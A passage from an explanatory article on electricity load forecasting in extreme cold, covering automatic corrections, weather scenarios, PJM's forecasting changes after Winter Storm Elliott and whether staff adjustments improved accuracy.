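The correction improves the forecast on one day and worsens it on two, so the absolute errors add up to 19.6 GW instead of 16.8 GW. In a ten-day heat wave with the same daily error, it would lower the total from 56 to 39 GW. At four days, the total would be the same with or without the correction. Switching the correction off when the forecast shows mild weather would avoid the errors it adds at the end, but would not reduce those on the first two days.

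More frequent updates can use the current morning's load, but that load may be misleading. An automatic correction based on load from the morning of 23 December 2022, before most of the cold arrived, would have lowered PJM's forecast for the 24th, as its staff did. Hu and colleagues also warn that rapid updates can make a model unstable.

### What operators changed

FERC and NERC found that some operators' short-term forecasts were too low in four of the five major cold events they reviewed between 2011 and 2022. After Winter Storm Elliott, they wrote that such conditions "should no longer be unexpected". They asked operators to consider risks over several days together, including load forecast errors and fuel shortages, and to commit plants early if necessary.

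A forecaster can run the load model on several weather scenarios. Suppose eight of ten scenarios give −5 °C at the peak hour and two give −10 °C. The Texas formula gives a load of 60.2 GW in the eight milder scenarios and 71.6 GW in the other two. The average is 62.5 GW, but an operator who planned for that would have a one-in-five chance of being about 9 GW short. The scenarios still don't account for errors in the load model, and the real weather may be more extreme than any of them.

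Recognising a risk doesn't make the forecast more accurate. Before Winter Storm Elliott, SPP listed the effect of wind chill on its load forecasts as one of seven uncertainties, but its forecast error during the storm was still 9%. Listing uncertainties helps mainly if the operator then keeps more plants ready.

Operators can also treat school closures as scenarios. An operator that expects heavy snow can prepare one forecast with schools open and another with them closed. It can then commit enough plants for the higher forecast and switch to the lower one if districts announce closures overnight. The operator doesn't have to guess the closures a day ahead, but it still pays for the plants it has already committed.

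#### PJM after Elliott

PJM's *FERC, NERC and Regional Entity Staff Report* (2024) describes several changes to its short-term forecasts:

- PJM runs additional short-term models trained on a longer history, which includes extreme weather that the main models' training period lacks.
- Its long-term planning model produces a range of possible loads, which staff use to check the short-term forecast.
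- Before adjusting a forecast, staff look up past loads and model errors at similar temperatures.
- Dispatchers receive email alerts when the weather forecast shows a large temperature change in a zone.

PJM also reviewed its staffing and commissioned an independent evaluation. By December 2023, it had made the staffing changes, set up a process for adjusting forecasts in extreme weather and put the parallel planning model in place. A year later, PJM marked all of its forecasting work as complete, including an extension of its weather forecasts from seven to 15 days. In August 2024, it had also introduced a tool for committing plants several days ahead, which can reduce the damage from a bad forecast but doesn't make the forecast more accurate. The trade site Energy Central reports that PJM also added an extreme-cold variable to its long-term load forecast.

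These changes address the right problems. The longer history can include the cold days of January 2014 and January 2019, and the alerts draw attention to fast temperature drops. PJM's forecast errors were small in the milder test of January 2025, but PJM has not published an estimate of how much each change contributed.

#### Does human adjustment help?

PJM staff's two adjustments to their preliminary forecast during Winter Storm Elliott barely improved accuracy overall. The first reduced the error by 2,400 MW for 23 December, but the second increased it by 2,277 MW for 24 December.

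The second result depends on which earlier forecast the final one is compared with. Sotkiewicz shows that at 5:45 a.m. on the 23rd, PJM's forecast for 8 a.m. the next day was 119,745 MW, or 8.6% too low. PJM's models update their forecasts every hour, so this figure may have come directly from them. If it did, the final forecast was nearly 2,000 MW closer to actual demand than the models' forecast, even though it was less accurate than the preliminary forecast from the day before.

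PJM's staff already had a method for adjusting holiday forecasts. According to PJM, they start at least two days ahead, examine the models' errors on the same holiday in earlier years and correct for any repeated bias. This works if the weather is similar each year. The Christmas weekend of 2022 was far colder than recent ones, so a correction based on past errors could easily be wrong.

Looking up errors at similar temperatures has a similar weakness when there are few storms to learn from. Suppose PJM's staff had responded to Elliott by adding 5% to every forecast in severe cold. Applied to Elliott itself, this would have cut the errors from 6.6% and 7.2% to 2.0% and 2.5%. But it would have raised the forecast for 27 January 2026 from 147 to 155 GW, although load never exceeded 140 GW during that cold spell.

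It is uncertain whether PJM overcorrected in January 2026. Enverus, an energy data company, reports that PJM's daily forecasts that week were consistently much too high and that Enverus's own were closer. If Enverus used similar weather forecasts, PJM's load models or adjustments must have contributed to the error. But Enverus sells a competing forecast, and PJM attributed its high figure to expected temperatures and demand growth, without mentioning an extra margin.

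Operators could learn which kinds of human adjustment reduce errors by saving the models' original forecast, each change and the reason for it over several storms. They should record any safety margin separately, because a margin that prevents a shortage can be worthwhile even when it makes the forecast less accurate.
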